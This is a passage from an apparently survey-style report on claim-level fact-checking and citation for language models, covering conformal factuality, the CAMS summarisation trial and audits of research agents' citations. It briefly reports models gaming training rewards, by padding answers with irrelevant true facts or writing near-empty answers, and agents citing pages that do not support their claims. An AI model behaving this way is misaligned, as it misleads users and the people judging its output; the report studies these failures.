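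The guaranteed success rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. A particular set may produce a cut-off that is too low or too high, and the pipeline then uses that cut-off for every question. With nine calibration answers and an allowed error rate of 20%, the true success rate has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 99 answers, the standard deviation is about 4 points. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions into halves for calibration and testing, the measured success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

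Small technical changes between calibration and use can make the calibration unreliable. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets. The researchers kept the questions the same but changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, or the quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Tests run at the calibration settings substantially overstated how reliable the models were at other settings. A developer who calibrates a full-size model and then deploys a compressed version should therefore calibrate again.

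### A robustness study from March 2026

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of conformal factuality for systems that answer from documents. The researchers again used biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, but gave the model a reference text containing what it needed for each answer. Any failure therefore came from the writing, the scoring or the cut-off rather than from search.

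They first criticize the usual measure for counting an empty answer as correct. Suppose a pipeline filters 100 answers, and 40 of them end up with no claims. Of the other 60, 45 contain no errors.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical factuality | Answers without errors, including empty ones | 85% |
| Non-empty rate | Answers with at least one claim left | 60% |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Non-empty answers without errors | 75% |

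The pipeline meets a target of 85%, but only 75% of the answers users receive are free of errors, and four users in ten receive no answer. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting all three figures. They also add sufficient correctness, the share of answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the question. At high factuality targets, every scoring method they tried kept only a small share of the true claims.

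They then tested the effect of mismatched calibration data by calibrating the cut-off on Mohri and Hashimoto's 50 labelled examples, which GPT-4 had written, and applying it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of answers without errors often fell below the target, particularly when the target was high, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Calibrating on 50 of Qwen3-4B's own answers avoided the problem. Some entailment-based scorers still met the target with the mismatched data, but only by removing many more true claims, and they missed it when Llama 3.2 3B replaced Qwen3-4B. A cut-off copied from a published study, or from the pipeline's previous model, is therefore not guaranteed to meet the target.

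Plausible false claims caused larger failures. The researchers had GPT-5 nano rewrite 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers as convincing errors, and kept a rewritten claim only if the model judged that it could have made that mistake itself. They left the calibration answers unchanged. The share of answers without errors fell sharply as the number of false claims rose, and in mathematics quickly even at 10%.

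In this test, the scorers often couldn't distinguish a convincing error from a true claim. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the test deliberately breaks the method's main assumption. The same failure could occur in a working pipeline if someone plants false pages in its collection after calibration.

Adding false claims to the calibration answers restored the guarantee, but the extra errors raised the cut-off so far that many more answers were empty. When false claims made up 25% of the test answers, the target held if the calibration answers contained at least the same share and failed if they contained only 10%. The developer also has to guess the share of false claims in advance.

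The labels in this study are a weakness. GPT-5 nano judged whether claims were factual, and on a sample of 200 claims it agreed with each of two graduate students about 77% of the time. The students agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the model was about as consistent as a person, but the claims were evidently hard to judge. A guarantee of 95% is therefore relative to GPT-5 nano's labels, which may be wrong.

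### Small scorers and large ones

Chen and colleagues also compared ways of scoring claims. On biographies, a small entailment model that compared each claim with the whole reference text did at least as well as language models prompted to give a confidence score. In mathematics, the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty, which makes sense because a mathematical step rarely restates a sentence in the reference.

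The paper puts the saving in computation at more than a hundredfold. Its own estimates for processing 2,000 tokens give a more varied picture:

| Model | Operations | Compared with the small model |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, the small entailment model | 4.9 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.44 × 10¹³ | 29 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.28 × 10¹³ | 67 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 306 times |

Of the three language models, only DeepSeek-R1 needs more than a hundred times the computation when it scores each claim once. All three would if they scored each claim five times and averaged the results, as they did in some of the tests.

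Using a larger language model as the scorer did not reliably help either. Larger Llama models performed better than smaller ones, but the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as the one with 32 billion. For a pipeline that checks plain factual claims against documents, a small entailment model is a reasonable first choice, and the money saved could pay for more labelled calibration answers.

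### Claims that depend on each other

The original method judges every claim separately, which can leave an answer that makes no sense. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematics example in which the filter removed an equation but kept the next step, which began "Setting these equal".

The same thing can happen with facts from documents. "The Harwick bridge was 18 years old at the time of the 1950 census" depends on the claim that it opened in 1932. If the filter removes the opening date, the reader can no longer see where the age came from.

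Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require coherent factuality, meaning that each claim must follow from the question, accepted knowledge and the claims before it. They had GPT-4o draw a graph for each answer, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. Their filter removes low-scoring claims, then removes any claim that relies on a removed one. They apply this rule during calibration as well, so the cut-off accounts for the extra removals. Applying it only after calibration also produced coherent answers, but removed more claims than the chosen error allowance required.

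They also used the graph to adjust the scores. Half of a claim's score comes from the claim itself and half from the median score of the claims that rely on it, so a claim becomes more doubtful when those claims are doubtful. On mathematics problems, the method kept close to 80% of the claims when 90% of answers were coherent and correct, and nearly 90% of the claims when 85% were.

A coherent partial answer is also a better starting point for repair. The researchers gave filtered answers back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. Before filtering, 28% of the answers had errors.

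| Error allowance for the filter | Errors after refilling, claims filtered separately | Errors after refilling, coherent filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 17% | 11% |
| 15% | 19% | 14% |

The guarantee doesn't cover the new text, because the model writes it after the filter has run. With an allowance of 5%, for instance, 10% of the refilled answers had errors. A pipeline that repairs answers this way should check them again.

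The approach only makes sense when claims build on one another. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and sometimes circular, because a person's birthplace doesn't follow from their job. GPT-4o also struggled to draw graphs for long answers. For most factual reports, a simpler rule may be enough. The pipeline can record which claims are calculations or conclusions, list the claims each one uses, and remove a calculation or conclusion if any claim it uses fails.

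### Choosing among whole answers

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method that writes many answers to each question and, without cutting any of them up, either picks one that scores well as a whole or replies that it doesn't know.

In the tests, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 20 answers to each question, and GPT-4o scored each claim on the assumption that the earlier claims were right. An answer's score is the product of its claims' scores. An answer whose five claims score 0.95, 0.82, 0.74, 0.61 and 0.30 gets 0.11, while one whose five claims all score 0.95 gets 0.77. Long answers tend to score lower because each extra claim adds a chance of error.

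The method discards answers below a calibrated cut-off, then chooses at random, by weight, among the remaining answers and "I don't know", which is never discarded. "I don't know" starts with a weight of 10%, and the 20 answers share the other 90% equally. If three answers pass, their combined weight is 13.5%, so the method replies "I don't know" with a probability of 10/23.5, or 43%. That probability falls to 16% if 12 answers pass and rises to 100% if none do.

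The calibration keeps the average share of replies with an error below the chosen allowance. As in the original method, a reply without claims counts as correct. Emmenegger and colleagues prove this guarantee for choosing among a fixed number of sampled answers. The method met its targets on biographies and mathematics.

Posterior sampling was clearly more useful than the original filter for mathematics. With targets of 60% or more, the filter left a very high share of solutions incomplete. Posterior sampling produced complete solutions more often, and the share of complete solutions among the questions it answered rose as the target became stricter. The filter removes claims from nearly every answer, whereas posterior sampling tends to decline the hard questions and answer the easy ones in full.

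On biographies, the result depends on how refusals are rated. GPT-5.4 acted as the judge, and no people rated the results. It preferred the biographies from posterior sampling when it looked only at actual answers. When it also rated refusals, it preferred the original filter, because it rated a heavily cut biography above none. The biographies that posterior sampling did return were also slightly more likely to contain an error, since the method can't remove one wrong date from an otherwise good answer.

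Posterior sampling also takes more work to set up. The biography test used 20 answers to each of 632 calibration questions, and GPT-5.4 had to label all 12,640 answers. For a text made up of separate facts, removing the doubtful ones takes less work and keeps more of what the reader wants. Choosing among whole answers is better when a partial answer is useless, as with a calculation or a chain of legal reasoning.

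## Whether the method reduces hallucination and misattribution

A controlled comparison can show whether claim-level grounding reduces errors, because it gives the same task to a system that uses the method and to others that don't. An audit counts errors in systems that people already use, so it shows how much error remains but not whether claim-level grounding would remove it.

### The CAMS trial

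Guan compared CAMS, the pipeline that writes from merged claims, with other news summarisation methods. Each system summarised all 5,622 groups of articles in the test set of MultiNews, a public collection. A group has 2.8 articles on average, each about 430 words long.

One baseline was a single prompt for a summary with citations to passages. Another, Attribute First, selects stretches of source text, writes the summary from them and keeps them as citations, but doesn't record when two documents state the same fact. CAMS and these baselines used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison also included two older summarisers, except in the citation tests, because they don't produce citations.

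| Measure | CAMS | Attribute First | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 84 | 76 | 59 |
| Citation recall | 81 | 78 | 70 |
| Claims that people judged fully supported by the cited text | 89% | 82% | 68% |
| Average time a person took to check a claim | 9 seconds | 14 seconds | 31 seconds |
| FActScore | 90% | 82% | 75% |
| Cited text per claim | 22 tokens | 34 tokens | 95 tokens |
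| Coverage of the story, from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Three graduate students each judged 255 claims from each system without knowing which system had written them. They saw only the claim and the text it cited, so a true claim counted as unsupported if its evidence was in a passage that the summary hadn't cited. Claims without full support made up 11% of the total with CAMS and 32% with the single prompt, but some of that difference consists of correct statements with the wrong citation.

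FActScore comes closer to measuring hallucination, since Guan could also compute it for the summarisers that cite nothing. By that measure, the share of unsupported facts fell from 25% with the single prompt to 10% with CAMS. Neither figure measures whether the news articles were accurate.

The method's lead over Attribute First is less certain than its lead over the single prompt. With 255 claims per system, the true gap between the method and Attribute First in human judgements could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percentage points, allowing for chance alone.

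CAMS also covered less of each story than the single prompt did, so part of its accuracy could come from writing less. Guan checked this by adjusting each system to cover more or less of the story. At equal coverage, CAMS was still more faithful than Attribute First, by about 0.10 on AlignScore (an entailment-based score from 0 to 1) at a coverage of 0.68, and by about 0.07 at coverage below 0.5. Neither baseline reached a coverage above 0.68, so the comparison doesn't show whether CAMS is more faithful in longer, fuller summaries.

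The largest difference was on facts that appear in several documents. Guan had the systems find the supporting text for 450 such facts, taken from reference summaries. CAMS found 64% of the supporting sources and Attribute First 38%. To check whether CAMS did better only by citing more, Guan tested a crude system that adds a second document to every citation. It found 57% of the sources, but its precision was 55%, against 75% for CAMS. Without claim merging, CAMS found 31% of the sources.

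### Which part of CAMS does the work

CAMS differs from the baselines in several ways at once. Guan ran two controls to find out which of them matter.

One control used the same claims, merging, selection and writing model as CAMS, but the model wrote without identifiers and citations were attached afterwards. Its citation precision was 79, five points below CAMS but above Attribute First, so recording sources before writing explains only part of the gain in accuracy. Recording them first also ensures that every sentence has a source. When citations were added afterwards, 11% of sentences had no citation good enough to attach, and claims cited an average of 1.3 passages instead of 1.8.

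In the other control, every system used the same final filter, which checks each sentence, tries to repair any that fail, and drops those it can't repair. The filter raised the single prompt's precision only from 59 to 64 and removed a lot of content. It helped Attribute First's precision even less, raising it from 76 to 77. Attribute First's recall fell from 78 to 63 and its coverage from 0.58 to 0.53. CAMS's precision rose from 77 to 84.

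Without the filter, CAMS was only one point more precise than Attribute First. On AlignScore, CAMS scored 0.91 and Attribute First 0.85, and the filter accounts for 0.05 of that 0.06 lead. Guan plays down the filter's role because 0.05 is a small part of CAMS's total score. On FActScore, CAMS leads by eight points with the filter and three without it. Extracting claims seems to help mainly by making failed sentences repairable, and a builder who extracts claims but skips the final check should expect a much smaller benefit.

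### Cost and limits of the trial

CAMS costs about eight times as much per summary as the single prompt. It makes 7 to 14 model calls instead of one, and reads about 15,000 tokens instead of 2,000, mostly because it extracts claims from every document. A summary takes 75 seconds instead of 10, or about 35 if the documents are processed in parallel.

Checking a claim takes a person 22 seconds less than with the single prompt, so the extra 65 seconds of machine time are recovered after about three claims. That is worthwhile for a legal or medical reviewer, but someone who skims the summary and checks nothing saves no time.

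Most of the reduction in checking time comes from citing short stretches of text instead of whole passages, which doesn't depend on claims. This change cut the time from 31 to 14 seconds, and Attribute First already makes it. Guan concedes that the last five seconds of the reduction may come from CAMS's shorter citations rather than its use of claims.

Guan lists other limits. The trial can't separate the effect of copying quotations from the effect of the rest of the pipeline, because it didn't include a single-prompt system that also copies quotations and has code locate them. It also didn't compare the pipeline directly with ProCluster, an earlier system that merges similar statements but writes no citations. MultiNews has been public since 2019, so the model had probably seen many of the articles and reference summaries in training. All the data were English news.

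Two further tests make it less likely that the result was due to chance. On WCEP, another news collection, CAMS had a FActScore of 89%, against 80% for Attribute First and 73% for the single prompt. With Llama 3.1 70B in place of Claude, citation precision was 79 for CAMS and 52 for the single prompt. But Guan built the system and designed the trial, so a repetition by someone else on different material, such as contracts or medical papers, would be more informative than a test on another news collection.

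### Removing claims from a small model's reports

A much smaller trial measured what a filter removes along with the errors. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write short cited reports on a laptop. Each of the 63 tasks used a recent research paper's title and abstract as the question and its reference list as the answer key for which sources a good report should cite.

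Chaganti tried three ways of handling claims that a verifier had rejected. The table's last column gives the share of the paper's reference list that the report cited, which differs from citation recall as used elsewhere.

| Treatment | Cited claims that their source supports | Right sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 38.5% |
| Drop the claim | 68.9% | 26.7% |
| Rewrite the claim | 65.9% | 29.9% |
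| Attach a different citation | 67.2% | 27.5% |

Dropping rejected claims cut the unsupported share from 56% to 31%, but it also removed nearly a third of the correctly chosen sources. Chaganti multiplies the two columns to get a single score for citing the right papers and representing them accurately. That score was 0.168 without treatment and between 0.184 and 0.197 with it, which Chaganti regards as no real improvement. Losing a citation doesn't always mean losing a fact, since another source may report it, but these reports clearly became thinner.

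Showing the model more of each source worked better. In a separate test with longer reports, Chaganti raised the amount of text from 400 to 1,500 characters per source. The share of supported claims rose from 44.6% to 58.1%, the reports contained slightly more claims, and the share of right sources cited stayed at about 40%. Some unsupported claims evidently arose because the model was given little more than an abstract, so a builder should rule out that cause before adding a filter.

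Chaganti scored these claims with one entailment model and rescored them with another, with no human check. The two models agreed on 74.9% of 9,226 verdicts, and showing more text helped according to both sets of scores. Even in the best setting, about 42% of the cited claims lacked support. This result comes from one small model and is weak evidence about large ones.

### Rewarding whole answers or single claims

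Developers can also use fact-checking to train a model, so that it makes fewer errors before any filter runs. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared two reinforcement learning rewards for this.

Their own reward is a single score for the whole answer. A program retrieves web passages related to the answer, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model checks whether the answer contradicts them. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any. The competing reward, based on VeriScore, is the share of claims extracted from the answer that the passages support.

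The two rewards encourage different behaviour. An answer with eight right claims and two wrong ones gets 0.8 under the claim-level reward. If the model adds ten obviously true claims, 18 of the 20 are right and the reward rises to 0.9, though both errors remain. The whole-answer reward is 0 in both cases, so the model has to remove the errors to raise it.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These are the results for the larger one:

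| Measure | Before training | Claim-level reward | Whole-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judging model prefers the answers | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

Both rewards reduced errors in long answers by a similar amount, but the claim-level reward also led the model to write vague statements and add true but irrelevant facts.

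Training with the whole-answer reward removed little correct content. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5. On PopQA, a set of short questions about often obscure subjects, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of them. Its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, and its right answers from roughly 20% to 18%. When the researchers made it guess, it was right as often as before, so it had become more cautious without losing knowledge.

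The comparison is imperfect because the whole-answer reward penalises only contradictions, while the claim-level reward also penalises claims for which the program found no evidence. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a claim-level reward that counted only contradictions, and the model again drifted towards true but less relevant statements. They also converted the claim-level score to a pass or fail at 0.5, but this still reduced the quality of the answers. When training let the model move too far from its original behaviour, it also exploited the whole-answer reward by writing very short answers that contained almost no information.

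Claims are still a reasonable unit for checking. Chen and colleagues themselves measured errors in long answers by having GPT-4.1 extract the claims and GPT-4.1 mini check them. The problem arises when a model trains on the score and learns to raise it without improving its answers, much as Lu and colleagues' trained splitter made its verifier more confident but not more accurate. Chen and colleagues' study covers only hallucination, not misattribution, because its models answered from memory and cited nothing.

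### Whether readers act on what they see

A pipeline may leave some errors for the reader to catch. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing the evidence claim by claim changes what readers do. Its interface splits a model's answer and the source papers into claims. It marks which of the answer's claims match a paper and which don't, along with relevant paper claims that the answer omits.

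Twenty-six researchers at NASA each edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars missions. One draft compared four papers, and the other defended one of them against critical reviewers. Each researcher edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to source text.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
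| Reliance (1 means the draft was left unedited) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the finished text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with the ordinary interface, but they kept about as much of its text. The differences in trust and usability were statistically significant, while those in reliance and confidence were not. People who trusted the model more also edited less with the ordinary interface, but not with PaperTrail.

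Time pressure is a likely reason. The instructions suggested 20 minutes per draft, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half the participants mentioned lack of time, and one wrote that "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the interface cluttered on a laptop screen. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also suggest that the display may have reassured some people and alarmed others, so that the effects cancelled out.

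The measure of reliance is a weak guide to accuracy because it counts how many words changed, not which errors were removed. A participant who corrected one false crew size would score almost the same as one who changed nothing. The study therefore does not show whether PaperTrail produced more accurate texts. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they had rushed through without using the interface, and real users may be just as hurried.

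The result limits what one can conclude from the nine-second checks in the CAMS trial. Guan's annotators were paid to judge every claim, whereas the NASA researchers could choose whether to check. Precise citations make checking faster for people who have to do it, but they may not lead anyone else to check, so a builder can't count on readers to remove the errors that a verifier misses.

### Audits of research agents

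Research agents search the web many times and write a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, audited 14 models working as such agents. Their program paired each sentence with its citations, downloaded the cited pages and tested whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows a selection of the models.

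| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

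For most of the leading models, at least 40% of the checks on the facts themselves failed, even though their citations nearly always led to a working page on the right subject. A reader who clicks a citation may take such a page as confirmation. Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table gives the share of citations whose page supported the facts.

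| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 42. Link quality and topical relevance stayed good throughout. Onweller and colleagues believe that the models become less able to match information to its source as material accumulates. If so, a pipeline that ties each claim to its source when the source is read should show a smaller drop, but the audit didn't include one. Another possible cause is that a report based on two searches makes fewer and simpler claims, which are easier to support.

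The samples were probably small. The percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 are consistent with fewer than 50 citations at each setting, so differences of a few points mean little. In the main comparison, the share of questions that produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests each model answered about 30 questions, although the study drew on a pool of 130.

The scoring was also strict. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding sentences that had no citation, even if it was meant for only some of them. When uncertain, the judging model failed the citation. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

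An earlier audit, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), produced much higher scores. It gave agents 100 research tasks written by specialists, half in English and half in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted each statement with its web address, removed duplicates, and judged whether the page supported the statement.

| Research agent, 2025 | Citations that support their statement | Supported citations per report |
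|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

These agents scored between 78% and 90%, while the leading models in the 2026 audit scored between 39% and 77%, even though some of the questions were the same. The audits used different agents, judges and rules for deciding which sentence a citation covers, so the gap doesn't show that research agents got worse in a year. CAMS's precision of 84 isn't comparable with either range for the same reasons, and also because CAMS summarised about three supplied articles, whereas the agents had to find their own sources on the open web.

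The number of supported citations (second column) matters as much as citation accuracy (first column). Grok's citations were slightly more accurate than Gemini's, but Gemini's reports contained nearly 14 times as many supported citations. If an audit reports only accuracy, an agent that says little can score well.

The choice of verifier alone can change such scores substantially. *DeepFact* (2026) tested verifiers on claims from research reports whose labels had gone through several rounds of review. Its own multi-step verifier was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an established claim-by-claim checker, and 14.3 points more accurate than a research agent adapted to check claims. An audit that uses a weak verifier may therefore measure the verifier's mistakes as much as the agent's.

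Test questions can also differ from what people ask. *DRACO* (2026) addresses this with 100 tasks sampled from tens of millions of requests to Perplexity's research agent. It grades reports against criteria that experts wrote for each task, and scores factual accuracy separately from citation quality. A report can therefore lose marks for a wrong fact even if a cited page supports it, whereas the audits by Onweller, Du and their colleagues would count that as a success. None of these scores shows which step caused an error, but *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation errors to individual agents within a system.

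### Medicine, law and news

Error rates also depend on the subject. Rao and colleagues, whose audit of invented web addresses is discussed above, put 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields to three models with web search. Across the models, the share of web addresses that didn't work ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Journalism had one of the lower rates and medicine one of the higher.

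The model mattered even more than the field. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of the web addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave didn't work, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's rate in mathematics was 4.0%, so a hospital that chose a system by its average over all subjects would miss the problem.

A medical citation needs more than a working link. In the clinical-guideline test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, nearly all of Claude Opus 5's quotations were genuine, but most of its claims lacked full support.

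Rao and colleagues recall the best-known failure in law, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York court in 2023 sanctioned a lawyer for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. A pipeline that can cite only documents in its own store would have prevented this, but it would not have caught the subtler error of citing a real rule that doesn't govern the case.

All of these tests examined models' answers to prepared questions. None observed lawyers, doctors or journalists at work, so the results don't show how many errors reached a court, a patient or a reader, or how many correct statements a filter removed before anyone saw them.

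## What happens when extraction is wrong

The checks described so far all start from a stored claim, so they depend on correct extraction. If the extractor misinterprets a passage, the claim still has a real quotation attached and may still score highly. If the extractor misses a fact, there is no stored claim to check.

### Errors that leave a clean record

Suppose the engineer's report on the Harwick bridge also contains the passages in the first column.

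| Passage in the report | What the pipeline stores | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge can carry lorries of up to 20 tonnes while the river is below flood level." | The Harwick bridge can carry lorries of up to 20 tonnes. | Lost qualifier |
| "Thomas Vane passed the project to Arthur Marsh in July 1931. He signed the final drawings that autumn, after Vane had left the county." | Thomas Vane signed the final drawings in autumn 1931. | Wrong name |
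| "Inspectors closed the bridge for six weeks in 1933." | Nothing | Omission |
| "The county appointed a new engineer in 1934. A flood cracked the east pier that winter." | The county appointed a new engineer in 1934. The east pier cracked in the winter of 1934. | True claims that mislead together |

In the first case, the extractor may quote only the words up to "20 tonnes". The program finds those words in the report, and the verifier accepts the claim because the quotation supports it. Even if the extractor quotes the full sentence, most of the words match. The extractor in *TriQua* (2026) guards against part of this problem. Its prompt requires a negation to stay inside the relation it negates, so "did not open" can't be stored as "opened" with a separate "not" that a later step might lose.

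The wrong name is hard to catch because the "He" in the quotation, "He signed the final drawings that autumn", could be either Vane or Marsh. *CREDENCE* (2026) shows where such an error can enter. Its method splits a sentence about Albert Einstein into claims, then uses a rule to replace "He" in the second claim with "Albert Einstein". That is safe when the sentence mentions one person, but in a passage with two people the same kind of rule could choose the wrong one.

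Finding omissions requires comparing the stored claims with the source. Guan could check CAMS for them because the news collection came with human-written summaries. The extractor had captured 81% of the important facts in those summaries, so nearly a fifth were missing before the pipeline began choosing what to write. Most builders have no such summaries. Wanner and colleagues split two sentences into claims by hand, one about Alfred Hitchcock and one about the mathematician John Nash, and found that the automatic methods missed many of those claims. Some of the missed claims had been merged into larger ones rather than dropped, which loses less information.

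Omissions can also make a disputed claim look settled. If four documents date the bridge to 1932 and the extractor misses the date in a fifth that gives 1934, the pipeline will not detect the conflict.

### When true claims mislead

The last row of the table could lead to the sentence "The county appointed a new engineer in 1934, and the east pier cracked that winter." Both halves are true and the report supports both, but a reader may well blame the engineer, because the extractor dropped the flood that caused the crack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit of all such methods. They can test whether a statement follows from the evidence, but not what else a reader will infer from it. The survey also found no criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

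Guan's test on DiverseSumm, the collection of news stories with differing accounts, comes close to measuring the problem. Two annotators looked for places where articles gave incompatible answers about the same event, then checked whether each summary gave both sides and credited each one to a document that reported it. CAMS did so for 61% of the conflicts, Attribute First for 22%, and the single prompt for 18%. Even CAMS failed on more than a third of the conflicts, though every sentence in those summaries could still have passed a check against its own source. The test didn't record what readers concluded, so it measures missing information rather than how many people were misled.

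The obvious way to catch these cases is to check the source for facts the text left out. *DECOR* (2026) describes a tool that does this to detect deceptive answers. It splits the source into small units, weights them by importance, and scores how the answer treats each one. In one example, a college has no elite partnerships, but the answer says only that it is "actively expanding" them. The tool flags the missing fact. The published cases also include a deceptive answer that the tool rated as honest.

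Checkers that start from the claim tend to miss half-truths. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) presents a system that requires word-for-word evidence for the full claim, but it lists as unsolved the case where a passage supports the claim and hidden context defeats it. *MisleadQA* (2026) cites a test for such cases called TruthTrap, a bilingual benchmark of factually correct but misleading information.

### Error rates at each stage of CAMS

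Guan measured how often each stage of CAMS goes wrong, using hand checks of 300 claims where a measure needed human judgement.

| Stage | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The claim's own quotation doesn't support it | 10%, or 6% after filtering |
| Decontextualisation | The extractor filled in the context wrongly | 12% |
| Locating the quotation | The program found the same words in the wrong place | 4% |
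| Merging | The pipeline merged claims that differ | 3% |

If the errors were independent, the share of claims free of all four would be:

0.94 × 0.88 × 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.77

The errors are probably not independent. A claim with a wrong name may also fail the quotation test, so the first two rows can count the same mistake twice. A long sentence full of pronouns is also more likely to cause errors at several stages. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, 88% of claims would be free of them, since the worst stage alone affects 12%. If they never overlapped, the figure would be 75%. The merging rate also comes from a different set of topics, so 77% is only a rough estimate.

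The figure based on the stage rates is lower than the 89% of claims that Guan's annotators judged fully supported, partly because the stage rates cover everything the extractor produced. The annotators saw only the claims in the finished summaries, after CAMS had selected well-supported claims and repaired or dropped sentences that failed its final check. Without that check, the annotators judged 83% of claims fully supported.

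The annotators also couldn't detect some of these errors, because they saw only the claim and the cited text. If the program found the right words in the wrong place, they saw the same text as they would have if it had found the right place. If the quotation used "he" where the claim named Vane, they couldn't tell whether Vane was right. They had instructions to reject anything the displayed text didn't establish, so a strict annotator would have rejected correct names too. The 89% therefore measures how often the cited text appears to support a claim, and the share of claims faithful to the whole article could be lower.

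### How small error rates add up

A reader usually relies on a whole text, and the chance that every claim in it is supported falls quickly as the number of claims grows. If each claim has an 89% chance of being supported, ten independent claims are all supported only 31% of the time (0.89¹⁰).

| Claims supported | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 56% | 31% | 10% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
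| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Errors often cluster in difficult documents, so more documents are error-free than if errors were independent. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) reports results for five models that extracted named fields, such as a date or an amount, from four kinds of document. The table gives GPT-5's results, with the last column calculated for comparison on the assumption that errors are independent.

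| Task | Fields per document | Fields right | Documents fully right | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 56 | 97.9% | 46% | 30% |
| Financial news | 7 | 94.9% | 70% | 69% |
| Data tables | 7 | 95.6% | 76% | 73% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 30% | 35% |

For the three tasks with few fields, multiplying gives a good estimate. For personal data, it underestimates the share of documents without errors. Even so, more than half of those documents contain an error, although nearly 98% of the fields are right. The insurance figures are consistent with a set of only 30 documents, so the gap in that row could easily be due to chance.

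A builder should therefore set a target for the whole text and derive the target for each claim from it. For ten claims to be fully supported nine times out of ten, each claim needs to be supported about 99% of the time. The builder could look first for the common mistakes Goh and Mueller list, in which models overlooked information, attached a detail to the wrong thing, or confused similar items, such as several dates in one document.

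### When splitting helps and when it harms

Splitting a statement into claims can go wrong, and studies disagree on whether it improves verdicts. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that whether splitting helps depends on which evidence accompanies each claim and whether the verdicts on those claims are right.

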